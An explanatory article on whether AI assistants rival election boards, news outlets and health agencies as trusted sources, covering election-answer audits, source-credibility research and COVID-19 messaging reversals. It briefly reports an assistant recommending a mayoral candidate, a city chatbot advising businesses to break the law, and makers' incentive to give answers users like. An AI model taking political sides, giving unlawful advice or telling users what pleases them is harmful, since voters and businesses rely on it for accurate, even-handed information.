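# AI Assistants as Rival Epistemic Authorities to Governments and News Media

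## What it means for an AI assistant to rival official sources and the press

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search feature that answers questions in its own words. Examples include the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, which also reach people who never open a chatbot. People now ask these products questions they used to take to the press or to official sources, meaning government bodies and public agencies speaking on matters they are responsible for. These questions include when to vote, whether a vaccine is safe and what happened overnight in a war. Researchers in political science, communication and philosophy study what happens when people accept an answer because an assistant gave it.

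### One deadline, three routes

A North Carolina resident who wanted to vote in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 might not have known when voter registration closed.

The voter could have gone to the office that runs the election, the North Carolina State Board of Elections (NCSBE). A week ahead, its press release *Regular Voter Registration Deadline Approaching for 2026 General Election* (2026) gave the deadline as 5 p.m. on Friday 9 October, because registration closes 25 days before an election. Anyone who missed the deadline could still register and vote during early voting, from 15 to 31 October, by attesting to their eligibility and bringing proof of address and photo ID. Military and overseas voters had different deadlines.

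A voter in Charlotte might instead have seen WSOC-TV's *Voter registration deadline closes in as midterms approach* (2026), a local television story by Zoe Penland that went online about four hours before registration closed. Penland gave the same date and early-voting exception, cited the board for the rule that late registrants must have lived in the county for 30 days, and linked to the board's lookup tool. Reporters shorten official instructions, and Penland left out the photo ID, so a reader who relied on this story alone could have arrived without it.

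The voter could also have asked an assistant. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, tested six assistants on fifteen routine questions about voting in North Carolina. One question was when a voter can register, what they need and when the deadline falls. An answer counted as accurate only if a voter could safely act on it, so the right date without a required step or document was marked incomplete. By that standard, the best assistant got 87% of the North Carolina answers right and the worst got 27%. The test ran in June and put each question to each assistant only once per language, so these figures are rough. Still, a voter's chance of getting an accurate answer evidently depended a good deal on which assistant they used.

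The assistants' answers also depended on how the question was worded. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gave the example of a voter who asks about Harrison County but forgets to name the state. By Warner's count, seven other states have a Harrison County.

People have used search engines to find official sources and news reports for decades, but a search engine returns a ranked list, and the reader compares the sources and decides whom to believe. An assistant finds sources, chooses among them and explains them in a single answer. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper on how AI tools affect human thinking, argues that readers who treat an assistant as an oracle let it judge who is credible as well as do the searching. An assistant can therefore rival official sources and the press in a way that a list of links to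 them could not.

### Epistemic authority

An epistemic authority is a source whose word a person accepts as a reason to believe something without checking it. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) Philosophers often set stricter conditions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger, under which a source is an authority for a person in some field if the person correctly believes that the source can and will help them reach the truth there, and if the source can do this because it is in a much better position to know. Researchers studying the public have reason to measure separately whether people accept an assistant's word and whether the assistant deserves it, because problems arise when the two differ.

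On either definition authority is relative to a person and a subject. Someone may take a pharmacist's word on doses and nobody's word on politics. (Whether people should let an authority's verdict replace their own reasons, or only weigh it among them, is a separate dispute.)

Legal authority is different from epistemic authority. The North Carolina board's deadline binds even voters who think the board is corrupt or have never heard of it, and an assistant's answer cannot change the deadline.

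Popularity is also a poor measure of authority, because a platform can have an enormous audience that doesn't much trust it. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey, found that trust in chatbots is closely linked to using them for news, whereas the link is much weaker for social media. This is probably because people come across news in their feeds without looking for it, so they don't need to trust it.

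Authority also does not depend on accuracy. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, Meta's Muse Spark twice wrongly gave the date of Election Day as 4 November, yet it was an epistemic authority for anyone who believed it. A government office that publishes only correct dates has no epistemic authority over a citizen who assumes that officials lie.

### Replacing, relaying and checking

An assistant can stand between people and institutions by answering in the institutions' place, summarising what they said, or judging whether they are right.

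The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a case in which an AI assistant replaced the press as a source of voting advice. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, wanted to help keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral race and asked Claude for strategic advice. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and then recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Newspaper editorial boards have traditionally given that sort of advice.

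Assistants also replace official sources in more routine ways. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the pro-democracy organisation States United put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4% of its answers overall, but in 88.2% of its answers about where to find the nearest polling place. According to States United, the second figure is higher because an assistant cannot match a voter's address to a precinct map, so it has to send the voter to the state's own tool.

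One example of relaying comes from Iceland. Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service of the University of Iceland, answers the public's questions about the European Union. Before an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume membership talks, its team tested an assistant that could draw on and cite the service's archive of expert-written articles. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson et al., 2026) reports that the assistant declined to answer when the archive lacked sufficient information.

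The use of AI assistants to check claims is most visible on X, where any user can tag Grok beneath a post and ask whether it is true. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025 and classified 17.8% of them as requests to verify a claim. Grok replies publicly, whether the claim came from a stranger, a newspaper or a minister.

In the Reuters Institute survey, a minority of people use chatbots for news. About a third of them do so to get the latest news, about a third to summarise it and about a third to judge a source's reliability. When an assistant relays a newspaper's reporting, the newspaper may lose a visit, but its facts still reach readers. When an assistant replaces the newspaper, readers may never learn that the newspaper covered the subject.

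### How an assistant composes an answer

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people rely on calculators, maps and clocks without treating them as epistemic authorities in the way they may treat a chatbot. It argues that relying on a generative AI tool is legitimate when the user understands well enough what the tool does and cannot do, as when a researcher has it summarise articles the researcher already selected. A voter asking for a deadline seldom has that understanding, and usually cannot tell whether the date came from the election board's current page or from old text about a previous election, which depends on how the assistant produces its answers.

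The company first trains a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, including government pages, news archives and encyclopedias. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The result is mostly a set of statistical patterns, drawn from text that ends at the date when the company stopped collecting. A model that has learned North Carolina's 25-day rule can count back from 3 November to 9 October, but it cannot account for a change that legislators made last month. During the 2024 campaign a spokesperson for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, acknowledged in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections* that the company did not train Claude often enough for it to provide real-time information about specific elections. Traces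 of the problem persist. De la Fuente and colleagues counted 36 answers in which the Chinese assistant DeepSeek placed the current election cycle in 2025.

Next the company trains the model to behave like an assistant. Human raters or other models score its answers, often against principles that the company has written, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Through this training the company shapes the assistant's tone, which questions it declines, how firmly it speaks on disputed matters and whether it sends voters to the election office. Outsiders mostly see the results and have to infer the choices behind them.

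Retrieval comes last, when the user asks a question. The assistant searches the web or a private archive and gives the model the text of some pages along with the question. The model writes its answer from all this and usually attaches links. Retrieval lets an assistant give a deadline that the board announced last week. Skipping it often leaves the answer incomplete. In the election test by de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of the answers without any citation were complete, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish.

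Retrieval doesn't guarantee good sources. Einarsson and colleagues had their Icelandic assistant answer the same 287 questions twice, once from the vetted archive and once from the open web. Experts objected to at least one cited source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to archive sources far less often, and only because the articles dated from 2011 to 2013. Giving the assistant a list of trusted sites to prefer raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%, which suggests that instructions alone give operators limited control over sources.

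At each of these stages, the assistant gets its facts largely from the institutions it competes with. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations in the routine answers that de la Fuente and colleagues collected. In the States United test, state and local government accounted for 41.5% of links and news organisations for 15%. An assistant has no clerk to set the deadline or reporter to phone the clerk, so if the board's page is out of date, the answer probably will be too.

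### Who answers for a mistake

States run American elections, and the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it. States United concludes that changes appear on that office's site first, and that no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for what it publishes about a voter's own jurisdiction. States United concedes that state sites vary in quality and that officials sometimes update them late, but a voter who finds a mistake on one knows which office is responsible for it.

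WSOC-TV has no legal duty to publish the deadline, but it has a named reporter and an owner, and a newsroom can correct a wrong date where readers of the original will find it. Einarsson and colleagues argue more broadly that editorial standards bind mainstream outlets, whereas blogs and partisan sites exist more to express a viewpoint.

The maker of an assistant is accountable for much less. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, the laws on AI developers that US states have passed or proposed focus on catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and mass casualties, and developers choose whether to disclose how reliable their products are on elections. An assistant also has no single published text to correct. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that two people may get different answers, as may one person who asks twice. A company that learns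 of an error can adjust the product, but no custom obliges it to find the people who received the wrong date.

An AI search product can change suddenly. In early February 2026, midway through the States United test, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only links. The summaries had mentioned a state election site 55.6% of the time, while the links-only responses never did.

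When an institution runs an assistant itself, the public knows whom to hold accountable for its answers. The Arizona Secretary of State's office, for example, is responsible for BallotBot, which it offers voters to "supplement, not replace" the help of election officials. Such tools can still be unsafe, as when New York City's chatbot for businesses advised firms to break the law.

### What the evidence has to settle

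Whether assistants rival official sources and the press is an empirical question, and it depends first on whether people switch. Some people who ask an assistant about an election also ask the election board, and others would not have asked anyone, so the useful comparison is between what each person does and what they would have done without the assistant.

The same baseline applies to accuracy. An assistant that omits the photo ID is no worse than the WSOC-TV story, and it may be better than a neighbour's recollection. Switching to an assistant is warranted if people end up with truer beliefs than they would have had otherwise, so the assistant does not have to be as accurate as the board's own page.

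Slant has to be measured separately from accuracy, because an assistant can get every fact right and still favour one side through what it includes and how it frames it. There is much more room for slant in an answer about choosing between Bass and Raman than in one about a registration deadline. Because a few companies serve very large numbers of people, a modest slant in one product could reach more people than a newspaper's endorsement. How much harm it would do depends on whether the answers change what people believe, and for how long.

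AI assistants can also affect whether their sources survive. Publishers say AI search has cut traffic to their sites, and they can block the crawlers that collect their pages. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI answers are less likely to cite sites that block its AI crawler, so publishers have to choose between letting Google use their pages and being cited less often. An election board is publicly funded and loses little when nobody visits its page, but a local station that sells advertising has more to lose. Assistants also rely on the press most where the facts are in dispute. When de la Fuente and colleagues gave the six assistants misleading claims about elections, news media supplied 40% of the citations.

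## What research on source credibility predicts

Whether an assistant rivals an election board or a newspaper depends on whose word people accept. Psychologists were studying that question decades before chatbots existed. They use the term "source credibility" for how expert and trustworthy an audience judges a source to be, regardless of whether the audience is right.

### The same article under different names

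Much of this research goes back to an experiment in a Yale history class, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). Students received a booklet of four articles on current controversies, with a source named at the end of each. The named source varied between students while the text stayed the same. Some read an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read it credited to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. Almost 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for Pravda.

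The students answered opinion questions five days before the reading, straight after it and four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings. Straight after reading, a net 23.0% of readings under trusted names had moved the student towards the article's conclusion, compared with 6.6% under distrusted names. The gap varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% under the trusted name and zero under the distrusted one, while on the future of cinemas a movie gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. The names made almost no difference to learning. Students got 84% of the factual quiz items right after articles under trusted names and 81.5% after the others.

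Four weeks later the gap in opinion had disappeared. Agreement with trusted sources had fallen and agreement with distrusted ones had risen, for net shifts of about 12% and 14% respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought that students had learned the distrusted arguments but refused to accept them. Over time, students stopped connecting the arguments with their sources, and so lost their reason for rejecting arguments they still remembered. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

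The subjects were undergraduates who had no choice about what they read, and no group saw the articles without a named source, so the experiment can't show whether the trusted names helped or the distrusted names hurt. Still, the delayed result suggests that someone who reads a chatbot's answer with suspicion may remember the claim a month later and forget the suspicion. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect on issues that people can't think of without also thinking of who takes which side. That probably describes a health agency and its vaccine advice better than it describes an assistant that answers questions about everything.

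### Expertise, trustworthiness and rank

A social psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the usual analysis, in which a credible source is both expert and trustworthy. A source can have one quality without the other. People who doubt a government agency may grant that its staff know the subject and still suspect their motives. People could easily trust an assistant's intentions but doubt its knowledge, since it has no obvious motive to mislead them but does have a reputation for making things up.

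Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the more credible source usually persuades more. Under some conditions, though, the less credible source does. For example, people who already agree with a message may think up more arguments of their own when they don't trust the messenger to make the case. The effect of credibility depends on the source, message, channel, receiver and destination (the kind of belief or behaviour at stake), so a general claim that people trust AI more, or less, than officials is unlikely to hold up.

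In the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski's account, an epistemic authority is a source for which a person holds a rule such as "if my doctor says so, it's true," which works like any other rule the person reasons with. People rank their authorities differently for different subjects and include themselves in the ranking. They tend to consult a highly ranked source early and stop looking once it has answered. A practical sign that an assistant has become an authority for someone may therefore be that they stop searching once it answers and, on a voting question, never visit the election board's page.

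Patrick Wilson, a scholar of library science, used the term "cognitive authority" in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983) for influence on a person's thinking that the person considers proper. He started from the premise that people learn very little first-hand and depend on others for the rest. He doubted that a librarian could be an authority on authorities, someone who needn't know a subject but can be trusted to say who does. Many people now rely on AI assistants to tell them whom to trust on a subject.

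### Choosing between experts without being one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who can't judge the technical evidence can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence the novice might still use, and each applies differently to an assistant, an agency and a newspaper.

A novice who can't follow the details of an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other avoids them, although Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies may show only skill at debating. An assistant answers any follow-up question at once, whereas an agency's press release seldom argues for the rule it states, and a newspaper article has a fixed length. This gives the assistant an advantage that has little to do with whether it is right. In the Icelandic tests, Einarsson and colleagues concluded that the quality of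 an answer gave no indication of whether its sources were trustworthy. Even fluent web-search answers never cited the country's most widely used and most trusted news source.

The number of other experts who agree is also evidence, but Goldman cautioned that additional experts count only if they reach their views somewhat independently. A guru's devoted followers, for example, add nothing to the guru's own word. A user who checks ChatGPT's answer with Gemini gets less confirmation than it seems, because both companies train on much the same web and both products may retrieve the same page. Similarly, a newspaper adds evidence for a press release's claim if it confirms the claim with a county clerk, but not if it only reprints the release.

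Novices can also look at what qualified judges think of an expert, usually by checking credentials. Agencies do well on this measure because they employ professional staff and answer to auditors and to courts that can overrule them. Newspapers have weaker credentials, and their reporters are novices too on technical subjects. Journalists rely on unbiased experts to inform citizens, according to a Reuters Institute paper on journalism and expertise (2026). The closest thing an assistant has to a credential is an audit, which scores its answers to a fixed set of questions. The audit by de la Fuente and colleagues would help a voter choose between assistants, but few voters will see it.

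Interests and biases are easier for a layperson to judge. People know that governments want to look competent and that newspapers have owners and loyal readers to please, so they can discount what they say accordingly. The makers of assistants also have interests, including a commercial interest in giving answers that users like. These are harder to spot in a given answer, so users may well assume there are none.

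The last kind is the track record, which Goldman considered especially promising because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. A novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will occur can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. A voter given the wrong registration deadline finds out when the office turns them away, but a reader given a wrong account of an overnight airstrike may never find out.

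Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects reliance on a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-option puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general facts, hard enough that students working alone averaged 47%. They then discussed five of the puzzles with a chatbot that argued for one answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, which Jones and colleagues count as equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw mistakes. The study used puzzles rather than news, but someone asking about an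 unfamiliar law is in a similar position, with little knowledge to check the answer against and nobody to correct it afterwards.

### Whether an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a novice who has found a source that really is better placed should let the source's belief replace their own reasons, rather than weigh it along with them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the argument to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For Raz, a legitimate directive replaces the citizen's own weighing of pros and cons, because citizens do better by following it than by deciding case by case. Zagzebski applies the same structure to belief. The authority's belief preempts the novice's other reasons whatever its content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the novice would have reason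 to believe the opposite. Zagzebski justifies this by the novice's own conscientious judgement that beliefs formed in this way are more likely to survive later reflection.

The case for deferring to a source rests on its track record. Suppose a source gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a person working alone gets 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the source will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A person who always follows the source will be right 90% of the time, but this falls to 82.5% if they back their own judgement in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random.

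People can use what they know to decide when to override an AI assistant. A West Virginia voter who notices that an answer about Harrison County describes another state's rules has a good reason to override it. Overriding improves a person's expected accuracy whenever they are more likely than not to be right in that disagreement.

Jäger, the philosopher whose definition of authority Lange uses, raised a different objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He argues that if people who already have good reasons for a true belief follow preemption, they replace those reasons with the bare fact that an authority agrees, and end up understanding less. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) argues that Raz's arguments about political authority don't carry over to epistemic authority because the two differ too much.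 A registration deadline illustrates the difference, since the state sets it and an assistant can only report it.

Applying this research to AI assistants first requires deciding whether an assistant can be an authority at all, and philosophers disagree. Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems might qualify if authority means being reliably better placed to know. *Experts or Authorities?* (2023) denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi replies to Hauswald that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce. That is a real defect, but it seems to matter more for who fixes a mistake than for whether to believe the answer, since people sensibly believe thermometers, which can't take responsibility either.

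Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues that their verdicts should not preempt a user's own reasons, because the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. A system with an impressive record may seem to have considered everything the user knows when it hasn't. It doesn't show the hesitation or incoherence that reveals a bad human expert. And users who drop their own reasons may get none from the system to replace them. Lange proposes that users treat an AI output as one strong reason among others and defer to it unless the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably missed.

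A general-purpose assistant rarely passes these tests on civic questions. Hardly anyone has validated it on a particular county's voting rules, and to find out whether a comparable authority disagrees, a voter has to open the election board's page, which is the step they hoped to skip by using the assistant. A narrow tool whose answers someone has checked in advance is more likely to pass.

### Why people both favour and avoid machines

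The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008 that audiences use mental shortcuts to judge online information. One of these is the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective and free of ideology. Someone relying on it could accept an AI assistant's account of a tax dispute while dismissing the same account from a newspaper with known politics.

Advice experiments offer some evidence that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. They told half the participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. They then calculated weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first guess and the advice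 that a person moved. It averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, so someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 in one case and 149 in the other. The difference is moderate, at 0.42 standard deviations (*d* = 0.42). The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers in the field had predicted the opposite result for attraction.

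In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants forecast how well business school applicants would do or how states ranked by number of air passengers. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The model forecast more accurately in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who had seen both perform had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human make larger errors usually did not lower confidence in the human.

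These results conflict less than they seem to. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm fail, and as Logg and colleagues point out, the participants in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no results mostly chose the model. People also favour their own judgment, so their preference for the algorithm weakens when the alternative is their own estimate. Together, these studies suggest that people start out giving machines some credit and withdraw it quickly when they see a mistake, which is close to what Jones and colleagues found with chatbots.

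Whether people prefer AI to humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people prefer AI (*d* = 0.27) when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, and more strongly (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* says people prefer AI for sales forecasting but humans for skin cancer diagnosis, even though AI detects skin cancer at least as well as doctors do. A separate meta-analysis of two decades of consumer research by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mild average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), which varied with what researchers called the AI and what it was for. These findings suggest that people will trust assistants more on registration deadlines than on whether a particular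 child should have a vaccine. That prediction may not hold, because assistants chat with each user individually, which may come across as personal treatment.

### Experiments that change the label

Researchers have begun to repeat the Yale method with AI as one of the names, and the results are mixed.

Labeling a message as AI-assisted sometimes makes people find it less credible. Long and colleagues (2025) showed 1,500 US adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and told some of them that AI had helped to make the posts. These participants rated the messages as less credible and the agency as less expert and trustworthy. Telling people afterwards lowered the ratings more than telling them at the time, but people who knew from the start learned less from the posts.

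In other experiments, the author's name has little effect on trust. Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, had 1,601 people in Spain and the UK rate fake news items on gender, climate change and COVID-19. Trust differed significantly by topic and by the reader's politics, but not by whether a human or ChatGPT had written the item. The experiment dates from June 2023, when few people had much experience of chatbots.

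*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) most closely matches how people encounter assistants now. Its 4,927 participants saw AI-written answers, which one group believed were ordinary Google results. On average, people trusted the answers less when they knew AI had written them. Adding reference links raised trust, even when the links were wrong.

Average ratings of a source can hide differences between groups. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 US adults health advice from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The human nurse had an advantage overall, though people generally saw the AI advice as competent. People sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI more favourably, so an assistant may gain authority among people whom official health advice fails to reach.

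Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political news headlines. Some saw a verdict on each headline from ChatGPT, and others saw a bias rating from Ground News, a service that classifies outlets by political leaning. Despite the paper's title, Ground News raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did. But readers discounted Ground News when the headline clashed with their politics, and conservatives gave it less weight, whereas ChatGPT's effect was about the same across the political spectrum. The comparison is imperfect because a verdict on a headline's accuracy tells readers more than a rating of its publisher's politics.

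None of these experiments attributes the same message to an assistant, an agency and a newspaper, so how the three rank has still not been measured directly. Label experiments also don't capture everything an assistant does. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but the chatbots also wrote their own arguments, which may have had more influence than the chatbot label.

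### Predictions

Research on source credibility predicts that people's trust in assistants will depend more on presentation than on accuracy. An assistant that adds links, writes more smoothly or sounds more even-handed should gain trust even if it makes as many mistakes as before. This prediction would be wrong if people's trust in different assistants matched the assistants' accuracy scores in audits.

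Assistants should also gain most among people who distrust officials and the press. A serious rival hypothesis is that trust is a general habit, so the people who believe assistants are the same people who believe election boards. Surveys can distinguish between the two hypotheses. If trust is a general habit, assistants mostly add another source for people who were already well served.

Mistakes should reduce trust in assistants more than the same mistakes would reduce trust in a newspaper, but only when users notice them. So trust in assistants may decline least on the subjects users find hardest to check, such as foreign news.

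An assistant's apparent neutrality should be easy to damage. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a survey experiment with 2,144 people, telling participants in a short message that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If politicians keep attacking particular assistants as partisan, people are likely to associate each assistant with a party, as they already do with newspapers.

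Finally, the effect of warnings should fade. A notice that AI wrote an answer, or that it may contain errors, could make readers cautious that day but have no effect a month later, when they still remember the claim. Testing this requires a follow-up survey several weeks after readers see the answer, like the one Hovland and Weiss ran in 1951.

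## What COVID-19 messaging did to trust in official sources

If AI assistants gain most among people who distrust officials, it matters how much of that distrust officials caused. The COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious case to examine because health agencies told whole populations what to do, often very confidently, and later had to change their advice.

Official advice can go wrong in ways that deserve different amounts of blame. Sometimes an agency makes an honest error, because it reads the evidence fairly and the evidence then changes. Sometimes it claims more certainty than the evidence supports. Sometimes officials choose a message more for its effect on behaviour than for its accuracy. The first US advice on masks involved all three.

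### Masks in the United States

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted that people should stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in keeping the general public from catching the virus. He added that if healthcare providers couldn't get masks, "it puts them and our communities at risk" (tweet reproduced in full by the shopping blog DansDeals, 2020). Both claims can be true, since nurses spend hours close to infected patients, but he didn't explain this in the tweet. A reader could reasonably suspect that the shortage was the real reason for the advice.

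Until it changed its advice, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended masks only for people who were sick or caring for someone sick. In the week of the change, a CDC press officer was still repeating this advice and said the agency had no new guidance scheduled, according to AccuWeather's *CDC reverses stance on whether Americans should wear face masks*. A day earlier, the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, had told National Public Radio that the agency was aggressively reviewing its mask recommendation.

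On 3 April the CDC reversed its advice and recommended that nearly everyone wear a cloth covering in public where keeping a distance was difficult. Adams said the earlier advice had reflected "the best evidence at the time". Courthouse News reported that he attributed the change to the realisation that many infected people have no symptoms but can still spread the virus by talking, coughing or sneezing. The CDC notice recommended coverings to stop people who didn't know they were infected from passing the virus on. It still reserved surgical masks and N-95 respirators for health workers.

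The February tweet was about protecting the wearer, and the April advice was mostly about protecting everyone else. If officials had explained that difference, the reversal would have looked much less like a contradiction. Adams conceded that the guidance "has been confusing to the American people", as Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends* reported. President Trump announced the new recommendation and said in the same news conference that he wouldn't be following it.

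Underestimating spread by people without symptoms looks like an honest error. The flat statement that masks don't work for the public was too certain, and Adams made it partly to protect the supply, a legitimate purpose that he didn't hide. If he had said that masks might help the public a little but that nurses needed them more, he would have had much less to take back five weeks later.

Old advice also kept circulating. PolitiFact's *CDC now says wear masks in public* rated a Facebook post from 27 April false because it gave the CDC's position from before 3 April. The rating was correct, but a month earlier the same claim would have matched official advice.

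### The WHO and airborne spread

The World Health Organization (WHO) took much longer to change its position. In February 2020 it said COVID-19 spread through droplets that landed on surfaces or reached people within a metre. On 28 March it tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and explained that the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of the WHO's statements, notes that some reports already suggested otherwise.

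Within a week, the WHO heard the opposing case directly from the aerosol scientist Lidia Morawska and her colleagues. They emailed its emergencies staff on 1 April and met them and the WHO's infection-control advisers by video two days later. According to Medical Brief, Morawska presented evidence that people were catching the virus from more than a metre away, and years of research on how this could happen.

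The WHO then revised its position in small steps. In July 2020 it accepted that short-range transmission by aerosols (particles small enough to stay in the air) in crowded indoor spaces "cannot be ruled out". In October it said this could occur in specific settings, such as restaurants and choir practices. In April 2021 it wrote that aerosols could stay suspended or travel further than a metre, and on 23 December 2021 it finally used the word "airborne". None of the statements in the timeline mentions or withdraws the March tweet.

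Because of the delay, early advice concentrated on handwashing, cleaning surfaces and distancing, and gave less attention to masks and ventilation. Nogrady (2024) reports that Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the agency should have acknowledged airborne transmission much earlier, based on the evidence available at the time. Some researchers think earlier acknowledgement could have saved lives.

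In Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), the epidemiologist May Chu defends the WHO by saying that it tends to be conservative to avoid putting out information that later proves incorrect. This is a fair reason for not announcing airborne spread in March 2020, but not for announcing that the virus wasn't airborne. A cautious agency would have said that it didn't yet know. The WHO's announcement is the clearest of the four cases of overstated certainty, and it became harder to excuse after the April meeting.

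### Vaccinated people who "do not carry the virus"

On 29 March 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky told MSNBC that the agency's data suggested "that vaccinated people do not carry the virus, don't get sick". She added that this held in the real world as well as in clinical trials. Fortune's *Scientists protest CDC director's upbeat vaccine comments* (2021) reports that researchers objected that vaccinated people could still become infected, although the vaccines were highly protective.

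Fortune's health newsletter, by Morris and Mukherjee (2021), ran the headline "It's official: Vaccinated people don't transmit COVID-19". Walensky had said the data "suggests" this, but the qualification was lost in retelling. The day after publication, Fortune added a note acknowledging the dispute.

The CDC corrected its director on 1 April, three days after the interview. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Walensky had spoken "broadly" and that some fully vaccinated people could get COVID-19. The remark had also undercut the CDC's advice from a month earlier, which the NZ Herald pointed out, urging vaccinated people to keep wearing masks and limit their contact with the unvaccinated. KION, a California television station, found that Walensky spoke imprecisely about transmission again that spring, after the CDC had told fully vaccinated people they could go without masks in most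 circumstances.

As the Delta variant spread, the CDC asked vaccinated people on 27 July 2021 to resume wearing masks indoors wherever transmission was substantial or high. Three days later it published part of its evidence, which showed that people infected with Delta had similarly high amounts of virus whether or not they were vaccinated. In *Statement from CDC Director Rochelle P. Walensky, MD, MPH on Today's MMWR* (2021), Walensky said that the agency had acted on the data available, some of which were unpublished.

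The July reversal was a proper response to new evidence, since the variant that prompted it was not yet common in the United States in March. The March statement, however, went further than the evidence available at the time. People who had heard in spring that vaccinated people don't carry the virus, and in July that they might, had little reason to distinguish the overstatement from the justified reversal.

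As Fortune's article acknowledged, too much caution about a very effective vaccine can also persuade people that it isn't worth having. This risk helps explain why officials were tempted to say "never" instead of "rarely".

### "Stay Home" in the United Kingdom

In the first British lockdown the government's slogan was "Stay Home, Protect the NHS [National Health Service], Save Lives". Unlike the other three messages, it was an instruction, so nobody could prove it false. Officials designed it to change behaviour, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the campaign was effective at maximising compliance.

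Officials had good reason to want a blunt message, because many lives depended on how quickly people stayed at home. The Inquiry cites modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020.

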